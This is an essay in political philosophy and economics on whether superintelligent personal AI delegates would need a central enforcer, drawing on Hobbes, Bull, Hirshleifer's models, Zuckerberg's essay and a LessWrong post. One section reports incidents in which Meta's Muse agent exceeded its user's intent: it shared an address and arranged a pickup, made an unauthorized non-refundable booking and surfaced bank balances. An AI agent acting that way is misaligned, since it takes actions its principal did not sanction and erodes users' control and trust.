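# Whether a society of superintelligent personal delegates needs a central enforcer

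## Personal delegates, anarchy and the proposal for a central enforcer

A superintelligent AI outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. If such systems come to exist and every person has one working for them, an old question in political philosophy will arise again: whether people who can all seriously harm one another can live in peace without an authority over them. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought they could not, and called the authority Leviathan. The contemporary philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view by considering the possibility of a "vulnerable world", in which some technology lets small groups cause mass destruction. Their critics reply that a balance of power, defensive technology, deterrence or binding commitments could keep the peace instead. Technology companies now sell early, much weaker versions of these personal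 agents, so the dispute has spread from philosophy into company policy.

### The order in question

A personal delegate is a superintelligent AI agent that acts on behalf of one person, its principal. Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives one of the fuller pictures of what life with delegates might be like. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. His title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that neighbors could settle their conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier thinks AI agents could make it so. In his example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a price for bringing diesel fumes onto the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays the family and its neighbors or drives around. Ten thousand residents' agents could form a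 coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes a similar world of "faithful representatives", each holding its principal's private information and constantly dealing with other agents, people and institutions.

Both writers focus on negotiation, but delegates could also do research, defend their principals and attack other people. These abilities are hard to separate. A delegate that can find security flaws in its principal's computer can also find them in a neighbor's, and one that can design a drug for a sick relative has much of the knowledge needed to poison someone. In a society of personal delegates, billions of people would therefore each have a first-rate negotiator, guard and researcher that could also be used as a weapon.

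Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean an order with no authority above its members. It does not imply disorder. Sovereign states live in anarchy, and most of them are at peace with most of the others most of the time. Delegates in anarchy could still make contracts, keep reputations and form alliances, but they would have nobody to appeal to when a contract failed. Krier departs from anarchy here, because he wants a court with the power to make the trucking company pay the fee if it refuses.

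### What an enforcer does

A central enforcer is an authority able to stop or punish any delegate or principal. A government whose police have no better agents than its citizens do doesn't meet this definition, because it is only one more party among billions, whatever its legal title.

Enforcement covers four activities: watching, intercepting, punishing and adjudicating. Suppose a principal tells her delegate to order synthetic DNA from which a skilled person could assemble a dangerous virus. An enforcer could learn of the order by watching. It could intercept the order by blocking the shipment, or by halting the delegate before it places the order. Punishing means fining or imprisoning the principal afterwards. Adjudicating means deciding whether she broke a rule, since she may be working on a vaccine.

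A society could have some of these four without the others, and each fails in different circumstances. Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught and who mind the penalty, and it comes after the damage. That delay is tolerable for theft, but punishment is useless against a weapon that leaves nobody to carry it out. Interception can prevent the damage, but only if someone has been watching closely enough. Adjudication is the least intrusive of the four because a court can wait for complaints, but its rulings are only advice unless someone enforces them.

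A central enforcer might police every kind of conduct, or only a short list of weapons, leaving people and their delegates to settle the rest. Krier is close to the second view. He would have the state keep courts, property law, contract law and criminal justice, and add an absolute ban on what he calls a "recipe for ruin", such as a simple method for making a devastating pathogen. He argues that people can bargain over a price for noise or fumes, but that no price would justify accepting a threat to civilization.

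A central enforcer with a short list of prohibitions may still need to supervise delegates extensively. If any delegate could make something prohibited, an enforcer that intends to intercept it may have to watch every delegate to police a single rule.

### The case for distributing power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the most prominent case for giving everyone a delegate. By July 2025 he was writing about "personal superintelligence", in a post where he also said Meta needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). He developed the idea in a newspaper op-ed in July 2026 and in a long essay on August 10, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls balance of power "the foundation of safety".

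He argues that because people want incompatible things, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them; it would have to rank some people's values above others'. Whoever held the only superintelligence would also gain at everyone else's expense. If everyone has one, he says, people with competing interests check each other, as they do in markets and democratic government. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

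He illustrates the argument with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side can often afford much better counsel than the other. He applies the same reasoning to business competition and computer security.

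The example is persuasive about lawyers, but a courtroom is a poor model of anarchy because it has a judge, rules of evidence and officers who carry out the verdict. Equally skilled lawyers produce fair outcomes there because a higher authority already prevents both parties from settling the matter by force. Equal skill also tends to cancel out in litigation. Whether it cancels out between a person making a pathogen and a person trying not to catch it depends on the technology, which the lawyer example doesn't address.

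Zuckerberg proposes what is, in the terms above, an enforcer that watches, intercepts and punishes, rather than anarchy. In the passage on misuse he writes that society's defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they guard against. Police and armed forces have more weapons and better intelligence-gathering than citizens, he says, and with AI they will also have more computing power and in some cases more advanced models. He wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models and to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. For biological and chemical weapons, he would focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

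The essay thus uses "balance of power" in two senses. It means that no citizen dominates another and that neither the government nor the public dominates the other, but also that defenders dominate criminals. These are compatible if the state's advantage is large enough to stop any one person but too small to subdue the public as a whole. Zuckerberg gives no reason to expect an advantage of that size. He also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what passes between a person and their agent, but does not explain how a company could help the police find bad actors in conversations it cannot read.

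Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, attacked the essay in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where one family's near-monopoly on dragons produced a brutal peace and a split in the family produced civil war. Nobody in that world, he writes, proposed to make the realm safe by giving every inhabitant a dragon. A fantasy series is not evidence about AI, but Newton's underlying objection is serious. Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that society cannot learn from by trial and error. On biological weapons, the essay recommends adjusting strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, which is sensible only if the first example is small.

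A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects on different grounds. It argues that pandemics, war and climate change call for collective judgment, and that a society is not necessarily fairer or more cohesive because everyone has a system advancing their own interests. Krier would answer that easy bargaining is itself a way of acting collectively. But even he would have the state deal with someone who wants to release a pathogen, because he thinks such a person has no interest in bargaining.

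### The case for a monopoly

The opposite position appears in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent subject, by a writer whom one reader addresses as Felix: *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* A technology is offense-dominant when attacking with it costs far less than protecting against it. Felix's argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will make it cheap to build extremely destructive weapons.
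2. At least one of these weapons will have no workable defense.
3. Mutual deterrence, in which each side holds back for fear of retaliation, breaks down as the number of armed parties grows.
4. Training an advanced AI gets cheaper every year, so the longer the technology spreads, the more intrusive and the less effective control becomes.

He concludes that a central authority has to reach superintelligence first and use its lead to keep everyone else away from the dangerous capabilities. His models for this enforcement are all directed at states. They are the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (watching), economic sanctions (punishing) and the bombing of Iranian enrichment facilities (intercepting). He expects the American and Chinese governments to become the enforcers after nationalizing the leading AI companies.

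The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A defender of wide distribution needs protection against every weapon that delegates could easily design, so Felix needs only one exception. He suggests two: mirror life, which is organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and a superintelligence whose goals conflict with those of people. This reasoning is valid, and it means that success in any single field, such as the encryption that already protects ordinary messages, is weak evidence against him. But whether an exception exists is an empirical question, and Felix gives little evidence that one does. He is open about this. He wrote the post in two hours, and he says that its title is a question because he is looking for an answer.

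He would let the public keep using AI, including superhuman medical researchers, as long as the authority had built in or monitored a refusal to make weapons. The restricted uses would probably come from robotics, AI research, biology, engineering and materials science. Even if only certain applications in each field were off limits, the restrictions would affect much of what anyone would want a research delegate for, and the enforcer would be supervising most of the world's laboratories.

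A reader replying to the post rejects both the premise and the remedy. The reader argues that a handful of people may be able to harm the strongest powers but will never be able to defeat them, because bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. The reader welcomes this ability to do harm, arguing that the masses gained political power once a peasant with a firearm could kill a knight, and would lose it if only governments could threaten anyone. This is the strongest argument for leaving dangerous capabilities in many hands, but weapons that frighten a government into respecting its citizens can also be used by those citizens against their neighbors.

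Felix himself relies on deterrence at one point. He thinks that if a few people end up holding all the power, those who care about the public could protect it by threatening the others with retaliation. So he thinks deterrence can hold among a few armed parties but fails among billions. Zuckerberg, in turn, relies on an enforcer. Neither man defends anarchy or wants an authority that governs everything. They disagree about how large the enforcer's advantage has to be and whether ordinary people may have the full capability before anyone has shown that a defense exists.

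### Two assumptions, and the agents of 2026

The problem is clearest if each delegate does what its principal wants, even when that is something terrible, and if delegates are roughly equal in ability, so that no one starts with a decisive advantage. These assumptions set aside the danger that delegates turn on people of their own accord and the danger that one person's delegate overpowers the rest. Any remaining violence comes from the principals and their situation.

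Equality is the more fragile assumption. Zuckerberg promises a free version to billions of people and sells additional computing power by auction, so, other things being equal, richer principals would have delegates that can think for longer. Krier suggests public vouchers to narrow such gaps. Self-improving AI is a larger threat to equality. Zuckerberg concedes that such a system might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of electrical power. At that rate, a system with 1 percent of the world's computing power would produce more intelligence than the other 99 percent combined. His remedy is for companies to build enough capacity to keep most of the world's machine intelligence under the direction of ordinary people, which means that somebody would have to maintain equality.

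The leading companies' models currently get similar scores on general tests. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports scores on one broad index of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 56 for Meta's Muse Wonder Full, and 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. On a test of legal work, however, Meta's model scored 13.1 and the nearest rival company's scored 8.6, about a third less. Models that are nearly equal in general can still differ widely on the task that matters, which in Zuckerberg's courtroom would be legal work.

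Today's agents are not delegates in the sense defined above. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes what happened when Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. It negotiated a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realize that anyone was coming. He had given Muse an "always allow" permission but assumed it would still ask him before accepting an offer, according to an Associated Press report summarized in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. In another case, Muse proposed a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

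Reuters later reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries the investigation, describes an employee who received two bank balances during a chat about fishing weather, though he had never discussed banking with the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* says another employee reported a non-refundable Airbnb booking they had not authorized. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed many of the strange messages to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to invent details.

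The price error and the booking are plain failures to do what the principal wanted. The visit from the buyer is harder to classify, because Robb had granted the permission without foreseeing what it allowed. It is therefore a strong assumption that delegates will obey their principals, even when selling second-hand goods. The assumption also helps the optimists' case, because it rules out wars that begin when a delegate misreads its instructions.

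### What the answer depends on

If no weapon of the kind Felix describes ever appears, ordinary courts and police may be enough, provided they keep pace with the delegates. If one does appear, whether they are enough depends largely on how cheap the weapon is and whether protection can reach everybody before it does. It also depends on how many principals would use the weapon out of malice or release it through carelessness.

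Two people who each want only to be safe might still have reason to strike first if each suspects the other's delegate of preparing an attack. Fear of retaliation might discourage them, but only if victims can tell who attacked. Superintelligent delegates might be able to bind themselves to promises in ways that people cannot, in which case some of the functions Hobbes gave to the sovereign would not require one.

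A central enforcer has to meet the same standards as everyone else. Krier notes that no outside party can enforce a contract against the sovereign, so the sovereign can break its commitments at will. If an authority is strong enough to stop any delegate on earth, it is unclear what would limit it to policing a short list of weapons.

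## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign, premise by premise

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the winners of the English Civil War had executed the king. He wanted to show that people who understood their own interests would agree to live under an authority strong enough to control them all. His argument runs through chapters 13 to 17 and has five premises:

1. People are equal enough that any of them can kill any other.
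2. People in that position quarrel over goods, out of distrust and over reputation.
3. When nobody can be sure of anyone else, the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower other people before they become a threat.
4. Promises to stop do not help, because nobody can rely on a promise unless some power compels both sides to keep it.
5. Neither a small alliance nor a large crowd without a leader can supply that power.

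Hobbes concludes that people can be safe only if they give their power to one person or assembly that can frighten everyone into keeping the peace. He calls this authority the sovereign.

The alternative is war, which Hobbes defines broadly. In chapter 13, he compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People are at war as long as they are plainly willing to fight and have no assurance of peace. A society of delegates could therefore go a century without an attack and still be at war in Hobbes's sense. He thought this condition was ruinous even between battles, because nobody farms or builds when someone else may take the proceeds.

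### The power to kill

Hobbes claims that although people differ in strength, the weakest can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, reads this to mean that people are interdependent, since what happens to each person depends partly on what others do.

States have largely ended this equality between citizens and the authorities. An assassin can still kill a president, but the police and the army survive and are far stronger than the assassin. Delegates could restore the equality, because a person too poor or frail to threaten anybody on their own would have a delegate expert in poisons, software and deception. A richer principal with a faster delegate would be an exception only if the advantage made her very hard to kill.

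Hobbes's argument begins with the premise that people are equally exposed to attack. That premise would be false if delegates could shield their principals from every attack. If only one principal had such protection, the others would already have a sovereign, or at least a candidate they could not remove.

### Goods, reputation and distrust

Competition for goods is the premise that delegates weaken most. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes recommends that people share what they cannot divide, take turns with it or draw lots for it, and submit disputes to an arbitrator. Delegates could arrange all of this in seconds, much as Krier's agents settle the price of diesel fumes, but somebody would still have to make the loser accept the result.

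Reputation is harder to bargain over. Hobbes says that people use violence over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A faithful delegate will serve its principal's pride even if it has none of its own. Taylor shows how a wish to be ahead of others can destroy cooperation that would otherwise be easy. In his example, retold here as a choice about weapons, two neighbors, A and B, each decide whether to arm. Taylor then supposes that each gives equal weight to his own payoff and to his lead over the other, so A tries to maximize ½*p* + ½(*p* − *q*), where *p* is A's payoff and *q* is B's.

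| Outcome | A's payoff | A's satisfaction when A's lead over B counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 2 | 1 |
| Only A arms | 1 | 2 |
| Only B arms | −2 | −2.5 |
| Both arm | 1 | 0.5 |

Going by payoffs alone, A does best to disarm if B disarms. The goods are the same in both columns, but once A also counts its lead over B, A does better by arming whatever B does. B's position is the same, so both arm and get 0.5 where they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to act in a way that leaves both worse off when both do it. Taylor thinks the problem of keeping order is usually a prisoner's dilemma even before anyone cares about status, in which case the wish to be ahead makes it more severe.

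Hobbes's argument depends mainly on distrust, which he calls diffidence, and doesn't require everyone to be aggressive or selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars now widely reject the once dominant view that his moral theory rests on universal selfishness. In chapter 13 he says only that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that others would be glad to live quietly but could not survive for long by defense alone. Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) calls these two kinds of people dominators and moderates. A moderate who can't tell which of her neighbors are dominators has reason to fear all of them, and her precautions then frighten other moderates.

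As evidence, Hobbes points out that people lock their doors at night, and their chests even at home, although they have laws and police. The locks show that owners can't tell which people are thieves, even if most people aren't.

Delegates might be better than people at telling whether a neighbor intends to attack. They could compare her purchases with her stated plans, or let each other inspect their records and source code. Inspection could reveal an attack in preparation, which is more than Hobbes's people could hope for. But a faithful delegate does what its principal wants, so proof of its obedience would reveal little about the orders it might get tomorrow. The principal's intentions can change after a quarrel or an illness. To rule out a future attack, she would have to permanently limit which orders her delegate could obey.

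### Whether it is reasonable to attack first

Hobbes says there is no way to be safe "so reasonable, as anticipation". By this he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. Kavka points out that an attacker may die in the attempt and that attacking shows everyone else she is dangerous, so a person who stays out of sight may live longer.

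The philosopher Jean Hampton doubts that farsighted people would fight at all. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she argues that people who expect to meet again would usually gain more from cooperating than from a single betrayal. On her reading, conflict comes from shortsighted people who take the immediate gain, and from the caution they force on everybody else. This is encouraging for a society of delegates, since a delegate could explain to its principal what she would lose next year by betraying someone. It would not help with a principal who understands the loss and doesn't care, because under the assumption of obedience the delegate would carry out the attack anyway.

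How much the risks Kavka describes would deter a principal from attacking depends on the weapons. A delegate that attacks remotely and anonymously doesn't put its principal at risk of being wounded in the fight, and hiding instead of attacking is difficult when billions of delegates can search for you. Hobbes doesn't examine the incentive to strike first closely enough, but his version of it is less plausible here because he imagines a lord who subdues his neighbors and then rules them. Someone surrounded by billions of armed principals would have to subdue nearly all of them before she was safe, and if she succeeded she would be the central enforcer. Hobbes allows for this outcome, since he says that people can acquire sovereignty by conquest as well as by agreement.

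### Promises without a sword

Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that people who see that war is bad for them cannot end it just by promising each other to stop, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He uses "covenant" to mean an agreement that at least one party will carry out later.

Hobbes gives the reasoning in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*. If two enemies agree to destroy their weapons, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Without a common power, any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the agreement void. The suspicion has to come from something that happened after the agreement, because a fear that didn't stop people from promising is no excuse for not performing. This condition would do little to protect treaties between delegates that kept improving, because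 each new capability would be a new fact that could justify suspicion.

Hobbes then considers the character he calls the Fool, who says it is reasonable to break a promise whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies, and that no alliance would knowingly accept someone who thinks betrayal is reasonable. The Fool can survive only through other people's mistakes, which he can't count on. This is a good argument, but it may weaken Hobbes's case for a sovereign, since exclusion from alliances could enforce promises without one. Hobbes limits the argument to cases where the other party has already kept its side of the agreement or a power exists to make it do so.

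Delegates could both strengthen and weaken Hobbes's reply to the Fool. They could spread the news of a betrayal everywhere at once, so a known cheat would find no partners, but a betrayal that nobody could trace would carry no penalty. The reply also assumes that a person on her own is helpless. If a delegate could guard, feed and heal its principal without anyone's cooperation, expulsion would be a much milder penalty.

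Hobbes also has a theory of agents. In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he says that a representative's covenant binds the person represented as if that person had made it, but only within the authority that person gave. Anyone who deals with a representative without knowing the limits of that authority does so at their own risk. The buyer who came to Matt Robb's door had run this risk, and a court applying Hobbes's rule would have had to decide how much authority Robb's "always allow" setting gave. Delegates could avoid such confusion by proving what their principals had authorized. That would establish who owes what, but the parties would still need a reason to expect each other to keep their covenants. Some writers hope to build that reason into the delegates' code, which would be another form of enforcement.

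Taylor's reading helps to explain what a sovereign adds. He treats disarming as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and asks whether Hobbes's people play it once or many times. If they play once, nobody should ever cooperate, even after the other side has. But Hobbes tells the Fool the opposite, so Taylor thinks that a repeated game fits the text better, although he admits that Hobbes says almost nothing explicit about time. In a repeated game, each party can cooperate for as long as the other does. With the figures in the table's last column, this works if both value the next round at more than two-thirds of the present one. (Taylor's condition divides the gain from a single betrayal, 2 − 1, by the difference between betraying a cooperator and mutual arming, 2 − 0.5.)

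The two readings call for different enforcers. In a single round, a promise that the sovereign will restrain everybody else only makes cheating safer, so the sovereign has to threaten each person directly. In a repeated game, many people would cooperate willingly if they knew others would, and the sovereign mainly assures them of this. An institution that only had to reassure people might be much smaller than Leviathan.

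Repeated play requires both players to survive, so that a principal who loses a lawsuit or a shipment can retaliate in the next round. The repeated reading is therefore most reassuring about theft, fraud and minor sabotage. For a weapon that kills the other principal, such as an engineered infection, Hobbes's bleaker reading is closer to the truth, unless someone else can punish the killer.

### Cooperation before government

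John Locke and David Hume both thought that Hobbes had exaggerated how bad life without government would be. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke holds that people without government already have moral duties, that promises bind them, and that everyone may punish an offender. But they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and reliable power to carry out sentences. They are biased in their own cases and punish too harshly, so they set up a government to remedy these problems. Locke separately objected to Hobbes's remedy, because he thought an absolute ruler more dangerous than the neighbors he restrains.

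Delegates could supply much of what Locke found missing. Before any dispute arose, two of them might agree on a rule and on a neutral AI to apply it. Enforcing the AI's decision would be harder. Anyone who punishes a dangerous offender takes a risk for everybody's benefit and would prefer that someone else did it. Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, observes that a system of punishment therefore requires people to have already solved a problem of cooperation. This objection applies both to Locke's private punishers and to the people who set up Hobbes's sovereign.

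Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) describes people cooperating without making promises. Two men in a boat row together because each can see that rowing benefits him as long as the other rows. Hume thought that small societies could live this way for generations, and he cited Native American communities that lived together peacefully without government. Hobbes had cited Native Americans to support the opposite conclusion, and neither man had good evidence.

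Hume agreed with Hobbes about large groups. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't help. A thousand people can't, because they struggle to agree on a plan and each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Delegates would make the planning easy even for a billion people, and could reduce free riding by tracking who had contributed. But an agreement not to make pathogens may fail if one person breaks it, whereas a meadow still drains if a few people shirk.

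In chapter 17, Hobbes also argues that small alliances are unsafe because a few extra fighters can give one side a decisive advantage, which encourages attack. He considers a group large enough only when its enemy can't see such an advantage. Among delegates, one new weapon could be as decisive as an extra army, so recruiting more members would bring less security than it did in his time.

Hobbes says a large crowd without direction does no better, because its members work against each other. He anticipates the objection that bees and ants manage without a ruler. He answers that among bees the private good is the same as the common good, and that bees lack the "art of words" by which people make evil look good. Neither would be true of delegates, because they serve principals whose interests conflict and would be better than any human orator at making evil look good. If they all pursued one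 shared goal, they might manage without a ruler, but they wouldn't be personal delegates.

### Whether such people could create a sovereign

In Hobbes's account, people set up a sovereign by covenant, each promising every other to give up the right of governing himself if the other does the same. This looks circular, because if promises are worthless before there is a sovereign, the founding promise is worthless too. If people can keep that promise without a sovereign, they could presumably also keep a promise not to attack each other.

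Hampton answers that people can found a state without having to keep promises against their interest. Everyone prefers having some ruler to having none, though they disagree about who it should be. They need to coordinate on a candidate, and once enough people obey one, it is in everyone else's interest to obey too. The ruler can reward some followers for punishing others, and the arrangement sustains itself. This account is more plausible than Hobbes's own, and delegates would be very good at the coordination it requires. Existing governments would be the obvious candidates for ruler.

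Principals may not hand over enough power to the sovereign. Hobbes holds that nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on their own life, and that any promise not to resist is void. He says this is why armed men lead criminals to prison and execution, even though the criminals have consented to the law. In his England the exception was nearly harmless, because a condemned man could do little against his guards. A principal who kept a superintelligent delegate for self-defense could resist much more effectively. If the same abilities serve for defense and attack, subjects who keep the means to exercise this right may remain strong enough to defy the sovereign. A central enforcer would have to reserve some abilities for itself or be so much more capable that a citizen's delegate posed no danger to it.

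### Persons or states

Hobbes makes a large exception for kings. In chapter 13 he writes that, because they are independent of one another, they are always in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. By his definition they are at war. Yet he doesn't ask them to appoint a sovereign over themselves, because this posture protects their subjects' industry, so their independence doesn't lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

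Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, built on this exception in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He denies that an argument about individuals carries over to states. A person has to sleep and can die from one blow, while a state can keep watch at all hours and survive the loss of many citizens. States are also very unequal, so the weakest can't usually destroy the strongest, and the great powers can impose some order. Governments trade, send ambassadors and keep most treaties without a world government to force them to.

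Daniel Deudney and Alexander Wendt reply that Bull's contrast depends on the weapons of the day. Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that anarchy is tolerable only while its members can't easily destroy each other. Nuclear weapons, on his account, have exposed states to the kind of danger that Hobbes's individuals faced. Deudney favors mutual restraints, like those a federal republic places on its members, rather than a Leviathan. Wendt goes further in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), arguing that increasingly destructive war and people's struggle for recognition will eventually produce a single authority over organized violence, perhaps within a century or two.

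The record since 1945 supports Bull so far, because no nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon against another. But it covers fewer than a dozen governments, each with a large population to protect and many officials who can object to an order, so it provides little evidence about how billions of people acting alone would behave.

Delegates resemble states in that they don't sleep, can watch many threats at once, and can negotiate constantly. But their principals are still Hobbes's persons, each with one body that a single infection can kill. Hobbes thought kings could bear the "posture of gladiators" because their subjects' farms and workshops carried on behind the frontier. An isolated principal has no subjects to keep working while she stands guard. Delegates also belong with Hobbes's persons on Deudney's test if they can build weapons that nobody can stop.

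Instead of staying isolated, however, people with delegates could pool their protection in cities, companies or existing countries. There would then be fewer parties, and each could survive an attack. These groups would be more like Bull's states, and might not need an authority over all of them to keep the peace. Each group would still have to stop its own members from building weapons, which Bull's states do through their governments.

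## When an order of armed equals is stable: models and experiments

Economists treat Hobbes's question as a budgeting problem. Anyone with armed neighbors must divide their money between weapons and production. Whether the neighbors can coexist depends partly on how much someone gains by spending an extra dollar on fighting.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer built the best-known model of this kind in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), which studies contests where participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above". His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers in California, and male elephant seals fighting over harems. He argues that such contests can settle into a stable pattern, but only in some environments.

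### Producing and fighting

Each party starts with a stock of resources, which for a principal might be money, land or computing power. It puts some of them into production and the rest into fighting. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, restates Hirshleifer's setup and notes that fighting effort covers both taking from others and stopping others from taking. If *A* and *B* are the amounts that two parties spend on fighting, the first party's share of whatever they are contesting is

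*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

The exponent *m*, the decisiveness parameter, measures how strongly a lead in fighting effort turns into a lead in results. If the first party puts in 1.5 times as much effort as the second, it gets 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, at *m* = 1. It gets about 55 percent at *m* = 0.5 and 3.375/4.375, or about 77 percent, at *m* = 3.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if *m* is low enough that returns to fighting diminish strongly, and if incomes stay above the minimum the parties need to survive. The condition on *m* matters because a party can use the resources it wins to fight again. The table below shows what happens to a party that starts with 60 percent of the resources if both parties keep spending the same fraction of what they hold on fighting.

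| Decisiveness *m* | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% | 97% |

When *m* is below 1, the gap between parties closes by itself, so rough equality among delegates would survive a small piece of bad luck. When *m* is above 1, the gap widens until one party has nearly everything, so equality would disappear quickly even if all the delegates started out almost equal.

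According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down into hierarchy or into what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way, eating what they find and guarding no territory. In a society of delegates, hierarchy would mean that somebody wins and becomes the central enforcer, while amorphy would mean that people stop building or storing anything worth stealing.

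### How many contestants

Hausken works out how the number of contestants affects how much they fight. In his version, all output goes into a common pool, and everyone fights for a share of it. If *n* equal parties each choose their best split between production and fighting, and the two take the same resources per unit, each party devotes a fraction *m*(*n* − 1) / (1 + *m*(*n* − 1)) of its resources to fighting.

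| Decisiveness *m* | 2 parties | 10 parties | 1,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99.97% |

Numbers matter so much because a party that produces less shares the loss with everybody else, while it keeps the whole benefit of fighting harder. (Fighting continues here even at *m* = 3, because the parties contest output and not the resources with which they will fight next time. A loser is no weaker in the next round.)

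Each party's income is what remains after fighting, so a large number of parties also threatens Hirshleifer's second condition. If every party needs a fifth of its resources to stay alive, Hausken's formula allows at most nine parties at *m* = 0.5, five at *m* = 1 and two at *m* = 3. On these assumptions, an anarchy of eight billion people is impossible.

The result depends mostly on the assumption of a single pool, though. A farmer in Peru doesn't fight a farmer in Norway for his harvest, because the distance makes it pointless. Most people have only a few neighbors who could rob them, and a world of many small pools is closer to the table's first column than its last. Delegates would connect the pools wherever they could act remotely. Billions of rivals could then try to take bank accounts, designs and computing power, but crops would still be fairly safe.

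### What decisiveness leaves out

The two world wars are a common illustration of how technology changes *m*, the decisiveness of conflict. On the Western Front in the First World War, decisiveness was low because trenches and machine guns let a smaller force hold its ground, so extra men and shells won very little. In the Second, it was high because tanks and aircraft let an army with a local advantage break through and exploit the breach. An offense-dominant technology raises *m* in this way if a modest lead lets one side destroy the other's means of fighting back.

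Some offense-dominant weapons would instead lower *m*. If a cheap pathogen lets anyone kill anyone, outspending your neighbor gains you little. At *m* = 0 both parties get half no matter what they spend, so neither has any reason to fight. The model therefore predicts perfect peace under the most dangerous form of Hobbes's equality. It goes wrong here because its formula only divides things up. It counts the resources that fighting diverts from production, but not the property fighting destroys or the people it kills.

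Some of the danger returns if the formula gives each side's probability of winning rather than its share of the resources. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses it this way, in a model where the winner of a fight takes both sides' resources. At *m* = 0.5, a party that outspends its rival by half then has a 55 percent chance of getting everything and a 45 percent chance of losing everything, instead of a guaranteed share of slightly more than half. A principal whose life is at stake is closer to this gambler's position, so a low *m* is no comfort to her.

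In Hirshleifer's model, the parties also know whom they are fighting, and they fight to increase their income. The model therefore doesn't cover anonymous attackers or people who want to cause mass death whatever happens to them. Hirshleifer's conditions are best read as requirements for peace among people who want to prosper, and meeting them would not be enough to protect anyone from these other attackers.

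### Groups and coalitions

People with delegates could pool their protection in groups, as the discussion of Hobbes suggested. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) replaces Hirshleifer's single actors with groups whose members each decide how much to contribute. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, a mixture of fighting and production then remains stable even when *m* is above 1 and when each member needs a high income.

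The likely reason is free riding. Each member bears the full burden of his own contribution to the group's war effort but shares the gains with the whole group, so he holds back, and the groups fight less fiercely than single actors would. Hausken adds that the balance is easier to upset when fighting between groups is more decisive or uses up more resources, when groups differ in how efficiently they fight, and when they are equal in size. More decisive fighting also reduces the number of groups that can coexist.

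This only partly helps delegates. A delegate that serves one person has nobody to free-ride on, so Hirshleifer's version still applies to principals who act alone. Within a group, delegates could keep records to catch free riders, but this would also remove the free riding that keeps Hausken's groups from fighting harder.

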